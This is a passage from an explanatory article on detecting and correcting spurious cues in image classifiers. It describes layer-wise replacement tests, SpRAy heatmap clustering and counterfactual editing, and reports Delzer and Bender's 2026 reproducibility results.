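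In a network that estimates age from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the variance in the output, and the 30 other concepts together explained very little. The remaining 22% is unexplained and could come from an unknown cue or be harmless. Rane and colleagues recommend a targeted test of any concept that ICON flags, because the method only observes the network and doesn't intervene on it.

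### Undoing a cue layer by layer

Wang and Lu's replacement test, described earlier, does intervene. It works on one layer at a time, replacing the responses at a known cue's position with those from a copy of the image without the cue. The measure $W_l$ is near 1 if the replacement undoes the cue's effect and near 0 if the effect remains. Because the replacement values come from the same network, the test avoids the unnatural zeros that complicate unit ablation.

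Wang and Lu also measured how much of the difference between the responses to the two images remains at the cue's original position:

$$\frac{\sum_p M_l(p)\,\lVert h_l^+(p)-h_l^-(p)\rVert}{\sum_p \lVert h_l^+(p)-h_l^-(p)\rVert}$$

where $h_l^+(p)$ and $h_l^-(p)$ are the responses of layer $l$ at position $p$ with and without the cue, and the mask $M_l(p)$ is 1 at the cue's original position and 0 elsewhere. A value near 1 means that the cue has changed little outside its own position.

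The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on the bird photographs, a collection called Waterbirds, and on the car photographs, called UrbanCars.

| Result for ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Difference spread before $W_l$ fell | 84.7% of cases | 79.6% of cases |
| $W_l$ fell and stayed low | 90.8% of cases | 86.2% of cases |
| Median depth at which this happened | 0.61 | 0.66 |

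Depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so in a typical case, replacing the responses at the cue's position stopped working a little under two thirds of the way through the network. The depth varied between images, so no single layer suits them all. Corrections made before this point also gave higher accuracy on the kind of image the network found hardest, beating the best corrections made after it by 7.4 points on Waterbirds and 6.1 points on UrbanCars.

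Wang and Lu call the change "lock-in", a term that may make it sound more permanent than it is. The test shows that changing only the responses at the cue's original position cannot undo the cue's effect. Changing the responses at other positions as well might still undo it.

The test can't discover a new cue. It needs a mask of the cue and a copy of the image without it, so someone must already have found the cue by other means.

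### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their 2019 study of the horse classifier, groups similar heatmaps and doesn't require a list of concepts. If a classifier recognises some horses by a tag and others by their shape, the heatmaps for the tagged photographs should be bright in the same corner and resemble one another. An inspector could then look at a few photographs from each group instead of checking thousands one by one.

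1. A program computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image in a category.
2. It compares each heatmap with its nearest neighbours and gives each pair a similarity of $s_{ij}=\exp\bigl(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get 0.
3. It treats the images as a network of points with links of these strengths. From the matrix $I-D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ the total for each image, it calculates a few numbers per image that place strongly linked images close together.
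4. A clustering program divides the images into groups, or a person looks for groups on a plot.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under difficult but realistic conditions. For most of their tests, they trained a ResNet-18 on datasets of only 1,000 images, including those set aside for validation. In one version of each dataset, the cue agreed with the category in 98% of the images, leaving ten exceptions in each category. Another version had a single group of ten exceptions.

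The networks learned the cues thoroughly. One network was trained to classify a small square as dark or bright, but the brightness of the background usually predicted the answer. It was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set. SpRAy's task was to identify which version of the cue each image had.

| Task | Cue | How well SpRAy's groups matched the cue |
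|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | brightness of the background | 82–100% correct in every group |
| Smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% correct in the small groups; no usable groups in the other version |
| Blond or not | gender | no usable groups in either version |
| Cancer in tissue samples | colour cast from the hospital's equipment | usable for only one category in one version; 65–99.8% correct in the other |
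| Maturity of ovarian follicles | size of the follicle | 63–97% correct |

The 20% refers to a group of 30 images that SpRAy had flagged as exceptions, of which only about six were. The failure with the watermark surprised Delzer and Bender because watermarks had been a standard example of the method's success. But every face in their images had a watermark, and only its opacity varied. Ten exceptions may also have been too few and too different from one another to form a recognisable group. The follicle collection, a real medical dataset with a natural cue, had more than 100 images in its smallest group.

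Even these results probably overstate how well SpRAy finds unsuspected cues. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender marked the groups by hand on plots. They also tried many settings, such as which layer to take the heatmaps from, and could judge the results because they already knew the cue. For the brightness task, a middle layer worked better than one near the output, but most other tasks needed a late layer. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't know the cue would arrive at the same groups.

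SpRAy found two cues that nobody had planted. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in that collection the bar appeared only on healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the photographs of faces, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. But Delzer and Bender didn't test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background, and heatmaps can highlight a mark that a network ignores. Pasting the bar onto images of cancerous tissue would be a simple way to test whether the network relied on it.

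### Editing an image until the answer changes

Delzer and Bender also used a counterfactual generator, which makes small, realistic edits to a picture until the classifier gives a different answer. If the edit turns a neutral mouth into a smile, the classifier probably uses the mouth. In one example, the generator made the watermark more opaque and left the mouth alone, and the answer still changed to "smiling". An inspector who had never thought about watermarks could spot the problem just by noticing that the person still wasn't smiling.

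A correction method called counterfactual knowledge distillation turns such failures into training images. It keeps the edited images that changed the classifier's answer but not the true category, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. The method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. It also raised the accuracy of the blond-hair classifiers, for which SpRAy had found no usable groups, from 72.7% to 79.1% in one version and from 76.2% to 87.2% in the other.

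Bender is one of the method's developers. The experiment also made inspection easier than usual, because a network trained on balanced data checked every edit instead of a human expert. The generator can reveal only changes it can draw, and it was trained on the same biased images as the classifier. On one version of the tissue images, the correction had no effect, and accuracy stayed at 75.4%.
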